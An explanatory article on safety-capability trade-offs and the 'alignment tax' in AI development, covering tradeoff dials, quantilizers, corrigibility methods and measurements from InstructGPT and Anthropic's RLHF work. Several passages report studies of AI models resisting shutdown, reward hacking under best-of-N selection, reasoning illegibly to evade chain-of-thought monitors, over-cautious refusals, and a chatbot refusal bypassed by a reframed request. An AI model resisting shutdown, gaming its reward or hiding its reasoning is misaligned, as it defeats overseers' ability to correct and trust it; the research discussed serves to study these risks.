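# Trade-offs between safety and capability in AI alignment, and why they make coordination harder

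## What a trade-off between safety and capability is

A trade-off between safety and capability arises when a step that makes an AI system safer also makes it slower to build, more expensive to run or worse at its tasks. Suppose an AI company has just trained a new model, and a rival is preparing a release. The company's safety team wants three more months to test the model, because it can write and run software on its own and nobody yet knows what it does when a task goes wrong. If the company waits, it will probably find and fix some serious faults, but it will lose customers and some of the money for its next model. Releasing now would keep its lead but leave its customers to discover any faults.

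The company in this example is a frontier lab, meaning a company like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models. A system's capability is which tasks it can do, and how well and how fast it can do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. A system is aligned, in the sense most useful here, if it tries to do what the people it works for want.

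The word "tries" in that last definition separates alignment from competence. The computer scientist Paul Christiano (2020) draws this distinction in *Current work in AI alignment*, the transcript of a 2019 talk. An aligned assistant can still misread an instruction and delete the wrong files because it isn't very competent. Christiano expects competence to improve as AI advances, but the alignment problem will probably persist. Safety is broader than alignment. A lab can make even a badly aligned system safer, for instance by keeping it off the internet, and it can deploy a well aligned system carelessly.

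### Dials and settings

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, calls choices like the three months of testing "tradeoff dials" in "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI" (2021). He asks the reader to picture something like a dial on an AGI, with one end marked "more safe but less capable" and the other "less safe but more capable". A tradeoff dial is any choice in building or running an AI system that has two such ends, and the setting is the position the developer chooses. In the example, the dial is the length of testing, which the company could set at zero, three months, a year or anywhere in between. Other dials include how much money and computing power a lab lets its AI control, and how many of the AI's plans a person must read and approve before the AI carries them out.

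"Capability" is used loosely here to include what a company can do with AI by a given date. Three months of testing reduce that, even though the model itself is no less capable, and in a contest with a rival the effect is much the same as having a weaker model. Byrnes argues that every approach to AGI involves trade-offs of this kind, so finding one in a safety proposal is no reason to reject it. The questions to ask are how bad the trade-off is and how to limit the damage.

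### The curve of best combinations

Some safety improvements require no sacrifice. In an invented example, a well-run team finds half of a model's serious faults in one month of testing and four fifths in three months, while a badly organised team at a second company needs three months to find half. The second company faces no trade-off yet, because by running its tests better it could release two months sooner with the same number of faults, or on the same day with far fewer. Extra safety starts to take extra time only once the company has used up such improvements.

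If one plots every option open to a developer on a graph, with safety on one axis and capability on the other, the options along the outer edge form a curve that economists call a Pareto frontier. From any point on this curve, the developer can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

A developer on the curve can move along it by choosing a different setting. For example, a company can test for three months instead of one, which finds more faults but delays the release. Research can also push the whole curve outward. Suppose a new tool finds four fifths of the faults in one month, as many as the old test found in three. The company can now release two months earlier with the same safety, or keep testing for three months and find more faults than anyone could before. It still has to choose how much to test.

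Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* draws the same distinction for people who want to reduce the risk from AI. They can improve safety technology, so that a developer gains more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, or they can raise the developer's "safety budget", the total amount of usefulness it is willing to give up. A small budget allows for a few extra safeguards, while a large one might allow the developer to forgo training or deploying a model whose risks it cannot bring down.

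It is less obvious what the two axes should measure. One option from Redwood Research is to measure safety as the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the probability that nobody else causes one. On this measure, if the company in the opening example believes its rival is reckless, three months of delay add risk as well as removing it, so even a company that cares only about avoiding disaster might release early. Another option is to measure usefulness as speed, relative to a developer that entirely ignores the danger from its own AI. A safeguard might then reduce usefulness as much as slowing everything the developer does by 20%.

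The curve describes some developers much better than others. It fits what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that takes the risks as seriously as any critic would but has, say, a competitor a year behind that it thinks must not catch up. Such a developer ends up on the curve because it chooses the safeguards that reduce risk most for the capability they sacrifice. The curve also fits a company whose safety-minded employees can win concessions up to some total loss of capability and choose what to ask for. It fits poorly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or staff who have not thought much about the problem. The company then has reason to pick the measures that satisfy those people with the least sacrifice, and these may do little for safety. It can give up a good deal of capability and remain well inside the curve. Redwood Research thinks such cases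 may well be the more important ones, which seriously limits the model, particularly when governments are involved.

### The alignment tax

The extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one is usually called the alignment tax, though some writers call it the safety tax. According to the definition on LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing on alignment appears, this cost can include developers' time, additional computing power or worse performance, as well as money.

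The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2017 essay cited in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, he compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

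Christiano made the term popular. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from the talk already mentioned, which he gave in San Francisco in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano imagines wanting an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and is also competent. When those two wishes conflict, the tax is the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

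The tax can range from zero to infinity. If an unaligned system reaches some level of performance with resources *R*, and an aligned system needs *R* × (1 + *t*) to reach the same level, then *t* is the tax. If Yudkowsky's careful project takes 50% longer, its tax in time is 0.5.

When the alignment tax *t* is zero, aligning a system doesn't reduce its capability, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Every developer would like to be in this position because, as Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in a 2022 paper, a tax gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

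When *t* is infinite, no amount of money, time or computing power lets the aligned system match the unaligned one. Byrnes describes this as knowing how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. On LessWrong, this extreme is called "Max Tax", where aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. Almost everyone expects the real situation to be somewhere between the two extremes.

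A safety proposal may still be useful if it imposes an infinite tax on some tasks, meaning that an unsafe AI could do them but the safe one never could, whatever resources it had. Byrnes would discard such a proposal only if the safe AI were also too weak to do better research on AGI safety than people can. Otherwise, the safe AI might help work out how to build a better safe system.

### Paying the tax and reducing it

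Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which means accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax until it makes little difference to them.

The EA Forum entry mentions both persuading individual actors to accept the trade-off and helping groups coordinate so that they all can. For example, a lab's leaders might come to believe that the danger is real and accept a three-month delay whatever their rivals do. Or several labs might agree to test for three months each, or a government might require it.

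Christiano sees two ways for researchers to reduce the tax. The first is to make the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align more competitive. Someone might think, for example, that a system whose beliefs people can read and understand is easier to align than a large, opaque neural network. Making the readable kind more capable would then lower the tax. The second is to find ways to align the algorithms developers already use that carry a smaller tax.

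On the graph, paying the tax means moving along the curve towards safety, and reducing it means pushing the curve outward. These two responses roughly match the two broad strategies that people concerned about AGI have argued over. Coordination between companies and governments is mostly meant to get the tax paid, and technical alignment research is mostly meant to reduce it. The match is loose in places, since a single lab can pay the tax without coordinating with anyone, and coordination has other benefits. When Christiano posted the main slide of the talk in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that strategy and policy work appears on it twice, once as a way to improve people's ability to pay the tax and once as a way to cope with AI's effects on the world. Shah thought better coordination often helps with both.

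The two responses are partly complementary, because technical work that lowers the alignment tax should make an agreement easier to keep, other things equal. Byrnes compares the alignment tax with ordinary taxes, where more people will comply with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%, even under the same enforcement.

### Why one lab's restraint may not be enough

If the tax is above zero, somebody has to bear it, and the labs face a collective action problem. In such a problem, everyone in a group would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Fishing boats that share one stock of fish are the standard example. Every crew wants the stock to survive, but a crew that limits its own catch mostly leaves more fish for the others.

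The company with the finished model is in a similar position. It alone loses customers and its lead during three months of testing, while everyone, including its rival, benefits from the lower risk of disaster. The rival can reason the same way, so both may release untested models even though each would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call the starkest version of this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) applied the term to the frontier labs. Some people inside the labs see their situation in a similar way. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who had signed a petition on slowing AI development, compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded that "we must coordinate to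 slow down".

Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they believe. A disaster would also hurt the lab that caused it, so a lab that thought an untested release was quite likely to be catastrophic would test for its own sake, without an agreement. If each lab would gladly test as long as the other did, the obstacle is more a lack of trust than the temptation to skip testing, and a credible promise might be enough. The dilemma is worst when the labs think the danger is small or disagree about its size, because the loss from waiting is certain and immediate.

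Byrnes lists factors that together could lead every developer to choose a safe setting. The alignment tax should be as low as possible, and people's selfish wish to keep their own AGI under control will help. The remaining factor is some legal framework or means of coordination, which Byrnes left blank for specialists in AI strategy and governance to fill in. Coordination would be hard even if developers only had to agree on whether to build AGI. With dials, they must also agree on how much testing and human oversight to require and how much access to money and computers to allow, and each choice means giving up a different amount of capability. Do tradeoff dials make coordination harder, and if so, should people who want AGI to go well put more effort into coordinating to delay it, or into the technical work of making it safe?

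## Why most safety measures cost some capability

To support the claim that no approach to AGI can avoid tradeoff dials, Byrnes gives four examples of choices that anyone building an AGI will face.

### Four dials in every project

Testing before deployment, the dial in the opening example, takes staff, money and computing power that a company could otherwise put into training its next model. But Byrnes points out that some testing makes a system more capable, because it helps the developers understand how things are going. A company that cared nothing for safety would still test its model until finding more faults was no longer worth another week of delay, so the trade-off begins only with testing beyond that point.

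The loss of capability also starts small. Suppose that one month of testing is best for capability alone. If a safety team asks for five weeks, little capability is lost, because the extra week catches nearly enough faults that customers would have noticed to make up for the delay. By the third month most of those faults are gone, so further testing delays the release with little benefit to capability.

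More human review can also make an AI safer but less capable. A person who reads each plan before the AI carries it out will catch some bad ones, but the AI can then work no faster than that person can read. If the AI may only carry out plans that its overseers understand, it also can't use good plans that are too complex for them. Some review is worth having for capability alone, because the reviewer may notice that the AI has misunderstood the task.

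The trade-off is probably harsher for access to resources. An AGI with unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers can do more, but if it is misaligned, it can also do irreversible damage sooner. There is no obvious point at which more resources stop helping, so even the first restriction may reduce its capability.

Byrnes's last dial is how cautiously the AI follows human norms and laws. A more cautious AI will do fewer things that people object to, but it will also turn down some actions that would have been acceptable and very effective. For example, an AI organising a medical trial might refuse to contact suitable patients because it can't tell whether a privacy law allows it to.

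Four examples don't show that trade-offs are inevitable, since Byrnes could have picked convenient ones. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, made this objection in an analysis of Byrnes's reasoning, but also found a better argument implicit in the list. Every project has to decide how long to test, how closely to supervise and how much access to allow, so these trade-offs can appear in any safety proposal. But Byrnes gives no reason to think that at least one of them must appear every time.

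Shimi suggests filling the gap the way computer scientists look for impossibility proofs, by trying to construct a counterexample and seeing what goes wrong. A counterexample would be a project in which even the people most worried about safety agreed that there was nothing more to do. This could happen if further testing and supervision were useless, perhaps because the model was so good at deception that no test would expose it. But then the worried people would want the company not to release the model, or not to build it, which would sacrifice much more capability. The other possibility is that everyone is completely certain the system is already safe, which Shimi thinks is wildly improbable.

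As Shimi admits, this isn't a proof, because nobody can yet define the terms precisely enough for one. There may also be other kinds of counterexamples, such as a project where extra safety takes very little time or money. Suppose a second AI could check every plan in a fraction of a second, for a hundredth of what it costs to run the first. There would still be a trade-off, but no developer would have much reason to skip the check. Byrnes's argument makes it likely that the alignment tax is above zero in nearly every project, but it doesn't show whether the tax is 1% or 80%.

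Engineers face the same trade-off outside AI. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) give the example of a simple controller for an industrial plant, where making the controller robust to the worst disturbances lowers its performance in average conditions. Safety mostly concerns the worst case, while capability mostly concerns the average or best case. A design could in principle do well in all three, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others.

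### The safe agent and the unsafe agent

A more general argument, from a post on LessWrong, is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. An agent here is any system that acts to achieve a goal.

Part of the reason is that removing unsafe options can never raise the best score available to an agent. Let *A* be all the plans the agent could follow, *S* the safe plans in *A*, and *U* a measure of how far a plan achieves the goal. Every safe plan is also in *A*, so the highest *U* in *A* is at least as high as the highest *U* in *S*.

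The two scores could still be equal, so the argument also requires the best plan to be unsafe. This is plausible for goals with no upper limit, such as making money, because more computers, more influence and less interference from people nearly always help. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI agents let people switch them off, cites a long line of theoretical work on why avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. But if an agent can finish its task, such as adding up a column of figures, a safe agent can get the right answer and an unsafe one can't get a better answer. The unsafe agent might make the answer slightly more certain by seizing extra computers to check it again, but no customer would pay for the added certainty.

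The argument also assumes that safety isn't already part of the goal. If the goal is to run a hospital without harming anyone, an agent that harms patients hasn't achieved more of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar objection to the claim that AI agents will resist shutdown. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because survival helps with one of them. But developers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and the agent may exploit whatever they left out.

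Even if a more effective unsafe agent is possible in theory, developers may not know how to build it. They can choose only among the systems their training methods can produce, and at a given time the safest of these could also be the most effective. Weak agents may also be harmless whatever they attempt. One reply to the LessWrong post suggested that every agent is essentially safe below some level of capability, probably not far above an average person's, and that unsafe agents become increasingly common above it. If so, experience with weaker systems will make the trade-off look smaller than it later becomes.

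*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that this trade-off exists in one narrow case. An attacker and a defender play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI gives advice that both can read. For a very broad class of such games, the AI can't always give the defender enough information to find her best strategy without also giving the attacker enough to find his. The players may be unable to work out either strategy from scratch, but once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier.

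Something like this already happens with chatbots. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy, it listed tactics to watch for, so anyone who wants the tactics can ask for them by claiming the same suspicion.

The theorem no longer applies if the AI can tell the two players apart. A company could screen its users, or the AI could ask follow-up questions that an honest person would find easier to answer. The AI could also give deliberately imperfect advice, but Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to work against this, because honest customers would get a worse product. The conflict also doesn't arise in every game. In one of their examples, the defender wins half the time whether the AI gives no advice or tells both players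 everything, but three quarters of the time if it publicly reveals only some facts. Holding back information makes the advice more useful here, although working out what to hold back can be computationally very hard.

### The quantilizer, an exact dial

For most adjustable safety measures, nobody can calculate how much safety each setting provides, but the quantilizer is an exception. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described it in a 2016 paper as an alternative to a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. Maximisers are dangerous because that action may exploit something the designers forgot to mention. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that aims to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

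A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. The AI ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, it imitates the person, and when *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximiser over everything the person might do.

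Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the person takes action *a*. The quantilizer discards every action outside the best fraction *q* and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It therefore takes *a* with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it also rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

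The table below assumes a person acting normally causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions. To show what the AI gains, it also assumes the actions' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Setting of *q* | Highest possible rate of disaster | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 0.9995 |

With these numbers, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the average score and allows up to ten times as many disasters. Lowering it further to 0.001 adds about 0.05 to the score and raises the limit on disasters another hundredfold, so a developer would have little reason to do it. Suppose instead that one action in a thousand is worth 1,000 points and every other action is worth 1. The average is then about 2 when *q* is 1, about 11 when it is 0.1, and 1,000 when it is 0.001. Low, dangerous values of *q*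 are tempting when a few rare actions are far better than the good ordinary ones, and people may want advanced AI for such actions.

The rates in the table are worst cases. Actual harm comes near them only if the harmful actions are also the ones that the AI rates most highly. Still, no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected rating. To guarantee at most 1/*q* times the person's expected harm, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, an AI can't be more than 1/*q* times as likely as the person to take any action. Within that limit, it does best by putting as much probability as possible on the highest-rated actions, as a quantilizer does. In this one case, the curve of best combinations from the previous section has an exact formula.

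The guarantee gets weaker when an AI makes many decisions. Suppose it makes two, with *q* at one eighth for each. No single action is more than 8 times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing, but a harmful pair of actions could be 64 times as likely. To get back to a factor of 8, the AI would have to rank whole pairs and pick from the best eighth. That would make it less useful. If the possible scores for each decision are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person averages 1 point over the two decisions, an AI that makes each choice separately averages 1.875, and one that chooses among pairs averages about 1.67.

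In a thought experiment that takes this to an extreme, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and neither choice is ever more than twice as likely as it would be with a coin flip. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. That program could be a dangerous AI, even though each trade was ordinary.

How well a quantilizer works also depends on the trusted distribution. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) shows that when the AI's stated goal is a flawed version of what its designers want, the guarantee still holds if there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score suggests. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either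 direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also ran small experiments on three simulated tasks. In one, a leg was supposed to hop forward, but the stated goal was to lean forward. The maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. In all three tasks, maximisers scored well on the stated goal but badly on the real one, where quantilizers beat them. Quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in the hopping task, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

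The maximisers in these experiments were both less safe and less useful, so there was no trade-off at that extreme. Language models show the same effect with best-of-*N*, in which a model writes *N* answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. An answer gets *N* chances to appear, so its probability rises by at most a factor of *N*, and *N* plays much the same role as 1/*q*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold", past which stronger selection distorts the answers without improving them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the scoring model may be accurate only on typical answers, while a large *N* favours untypical ones, and proposes marking down answers that look unfamiliar. A developer who knew where the threshold was would stop there for the sake of capability alone, so the real trade-off is among the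 settings below it.

### Where other proposals lose capability

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes two ways a proposal can be uncompetitive. Training the system may take so many resources that a leading team would lose its whole lead, or the finished system may be unable to do what people want from AGI. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe in the sense that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else.

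In a proposal called amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers. The person then answers harder questions with the improved model, and the process repeats. In the limit, the model behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting each other. Proponents hope the model will be safe because all of its thinking resembles human thinking, but this may also limit what it can do. If a problem requires a flash of insight that no tree of people could replicate, the model can't solve it either.

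Developers could loosen this limit by training the model to win the person's approval instead of imitating the person. It might then produce ideas that nobody would have thought of, as well as bad ideas that sound convincing. Hubinger also considers training a model to do well at some task while staying within a fixed distance of imitation. This is close to a quantilizer, and changing the permitted distance adjusts the trade-off between safety and capability.

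In debate, a model argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever copy wins. This method limits capability mainly by limiting training. AI systems became very strong at Go by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, but a human judge can hear only so many debates. Developers could train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, which would be faster but might create new safety problems. Once trained, a debater may be less restricted in what it can do. In theory, strong enough debaters that can cross-examine each other could convince a judge of the right answer to problems far harder than the judge could solve alone.

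Other proposals leave out a dangerous ability. With "microscope AI", people study what a model has learned and make the decisions themselves. That might suit a chief executive who makes a few important decisions, but it would be far too expensive for the millions of small ones a company might want to automate. "STEM AI" learns only science, engineering and mathematics and never models people, which should make it worse at deceiving them. As Hubinger notes, it also can't help to align other AI systems with people. Anwar and colleagues describe a milder version for the AI agents that companies now sell, in which the developer specifies how the agent should do a task as well as what it should achieve. This prevents some unwanted behaviour that the developer didn't foresee, but it also prevents some inventive solutions.

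A toy example shows how deference to human correction reduces an agent's capability. Thorstad examines a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) for training agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the run last longer. The training rewards them for making every possible length equally likely. Suppose a short run allows time for one coin and a long run for two. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two coins. The indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If a long run allowed time for 100 coins, the indifferent agent would still press the button only half the time and would average 50.5.

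Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad notes that they acknowledge the problem. He also doubts that safety requires giving up so much usefulness, since measures that sacrifice less may work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that three older models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when it would have interrupted their task. A plain instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Such an instruction sacrifices practically nothing, but these tests used sets of maths problems and give little idea of what a much more capable system would do when more was at stake.

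Other methods of teaching deference may reduce capability less. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), small agents that had learned to accept correction reached their goal in every test run where nobody could send a correction, and agents trained in other ways did no better. Such an agent loses performance only when somebody corrects it. It then gives up whatever it would have achieved by carrying on, which is no real loss if the person was right to stop it. But giving an AI an ordinary goal probably won't also make it deferential. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward signal can make an agent that maximises it meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction, so the developer has to add something that sometimes overrides the task.

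Keeping a model's reasoning readable is another safety measure that may reduce capability. Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it to look for dangerous plans. This works only if a model that needs to reason its way to a harmful action does so in words the reader can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the model might instead reason illegibly, in code, or without writing anything down. If one of these were faster or more effective, a developer that insisted on plain words would have a slower or weaker model. Frontier labs and researchers largely agree that readable reasoning is valuable and under threat, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). For now, though, it sacrifices unusually little capability, because writing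 out the steps also helps models solve problems.

### When customers want safety too

Customers often don't distinguish safety from capability. A company that buys a coding assistant will count every wrongly deleted file against it, whether the cause was incompetence or misalignment. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* presents the view that building AIs and aligning them could be complementary, like building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing. The boundary is blurred even inside AI companies, and *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) doubts how far safety researchers can be distinguished from capability researchers. Some training methods have improved safety and capability at once. Anwar and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from an AI's feedback based on written principles. It produced better results on both helpfulness and harmlessness than the previous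 standard method.

A strong objection to the idea that safety is always a sacrifice is that some products can't be sold unless they are safe. *When is AI safety research harmful* imagines household robots that kill babies while cleaning. Nobody would buy them, so a manufacturer has to solve that problem to have a product at all. The same is true of any fault that is common enough for customers to notice and that hurts the customers themselves. There is little trade-off in fixing these faults, because the safe product is also the profitable one. Much of the testing that companies do is meant to fix such faults, as is most of the work on getting models to follow instructions.

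Customers are poor judges of rare faults. If a system causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, a customer who uses it a hundred times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The company, with its millions of uses, would soon find out and have good reason to act. But neither can learn this way about a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens, or about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise. Testing for such failures therefore still takes extra months without producing anything that customers will pay for.

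Customers also have less reason to care about harm to other people than harm to themselves. A business will be careful about giving an AI access to its own bank account, but it has less to lose if giving the AI unrestricted internet access enables an attack on someone else. The law can partly correct for this by making developers pay for the damage. Byrnes doubts that liability insurance would work for the worst accidents, since insurers can't price something so new and strange, and after a large enough catastrophe there would be nobody left to sue.

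Customers prefer the less safe version of some AI behaviours. Honest users of a chatbot lose out when it refuses to discuss tactics that an attacker could also use, and a firm may prefer an AI that interprets the law generously in its favour. Human review could become another example. While an AI makes frequent mistakes, its users will want to check its plans for their own sake. Once it makes very few, checking will seem to them a waste of time, and the main reason left to do it will be to prevent a rare disaster of a kind none of them has seen.

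## How large the cost is

Whether an alignment tax is closer to 1% or 80% depends on which costs one counts. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, separates three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does at some task than an unaligned version. A development tax is what a company spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

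If a company tests its new model for three months, the delay is a time-to-deployment tax and the testers' salaries are a development tax. There is a performance tax only if fixing the faults they find makes the model worse at something else.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) describes the same taxes in terms of how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready about as soon. Roughly, a performance tax reduces performance-competitiveness, a development tax reduces cost-competitiveness, and a time-to-deployment tax reduces date-competitiveness.

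The match isn't exact, because cost-competitiveness includes the cost of running a system and Leike's development tax doesn't. For example, a company that pays people to approve an AI's plans bears that cost every day the AI runs. Date-competitiveness also covers the whole time it takes to invent a system, while Leike's time-to-deployment tax starts only once there is a trained model to align. A safe kind of AI that needed ten more years of basic research might have a small time-to-deployment tax and still arrive far too late.

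Whether delay, lower capability or a higher price matters most depends on how the competition unfolds. Kokotajlo imagines a case where the first AI system to reach some level of ability quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A project that finishes 100 days later then loses, even if its system would be twice as capable and half the price. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually across several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but being slightly less capable or more expensive year after year might. In a long political struggle between a few powerful groups, each would want the most capable AI advisers and would care less about the price.

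### Lost performance as extra computing power

A five-point drop on a translation test is hard to compare with a five-point drop on a maths test, and neither is a good measure of the cost in money. Leike therefore suggests measuring how much more computing power the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. For example, if the aligned model can match the unaligned one only by always writing two answers and keeping the better one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

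Leike's other example gives a tax of 40%, but it should be 30%. The aligned model needs to write four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, so over 100 tasks it writes 130 answers, while the unaligned model writes 100. Leike multiplies 4 by 10%, which counts all four answers as extra, even though the unaligned model also writes one answer to each of those tasks. In general, if every answer takes the same computing power, writing *N* answers on a fraction *f* of tasks and one on the rest is a tax of *f* × (*N* − 1).

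The size of the tax also depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. Suppose an unaligned model solves 75% of some programming problems and its aligned version solves 50%. If the aligned model's attempts succeed or fail independently, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time, which matches the unaligned model. Always making two attempts is a 100% tax. But if a program can check the first attempt, the model needs a second one only half the time, and the tax falls to 50% plus the compute used for checking. If nobody can tell which attempt is right, the second is of little use. If the aligned model can no longer solve a problem at all, more attempts won't help, so the tax on that problem is infinite.

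How much tax a company can tolerate also varies. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch, but that a far higher tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, advises developers to stop training when the tax gets too large, typically when it exceeds 2–5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

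### The first measurements

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance a language model lost when they aligned it, and reported how much computing power the alignment took. They paid 40 contractors to write good answers to people's requests and to rank answers written by models. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on these answers and rankings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people would rank highly.

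InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training recovered most of the lost performance. With this change, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on the continuation test but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation.

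For OpenAI's customers' tasks, the performance tax was strongly negative. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The tests that revealed a tax were a poor guide to what customers lost, because only about 18% of customers' requests involved classification or answering questions, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

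The computing power for alignment was also small. InstructGPT's main training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, so most of the money presumably went on people, data and experiments. Much of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the share may be smaller for a far more expensive model. In practice, Leike notes, companies spend more on aligning their larger models because more is at stake.

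The delay shrank with practice. According to Leike, aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months of collecting requests and answers, training, debugging and testing. By the time he wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse much of the code and data.

InstructGPT was trained mostly to be helpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models to be harmless, and compared models of different sizes on seven standard tests. Small models got worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better on average when tested without examples in the prompt, and did about as well as before when tested with them. They asked whether alignment training compromises capability and, for large models, answered with "an almost-categorical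 no". They also warned that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusion. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found that milder measures, such as a carefully written prompt, didn't harm large models' performance.

This was good news, but the seven tests mostly measured knowledge and language skills, and a harmless model would have little reason to refuse such questions. Bai and colleagues found a clear tension between helpfulness and harmlessness on requests where the two conflict. Scoring models trained to judge answers by one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model trained only to be helpful was also much easier to provoke into harmful answers. Larger scoring models were better at judging both qualities at once, so size seemed to help here as well.

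### The tax on reasoning models

The alignment tax does not always disappear in larger models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a large one in reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

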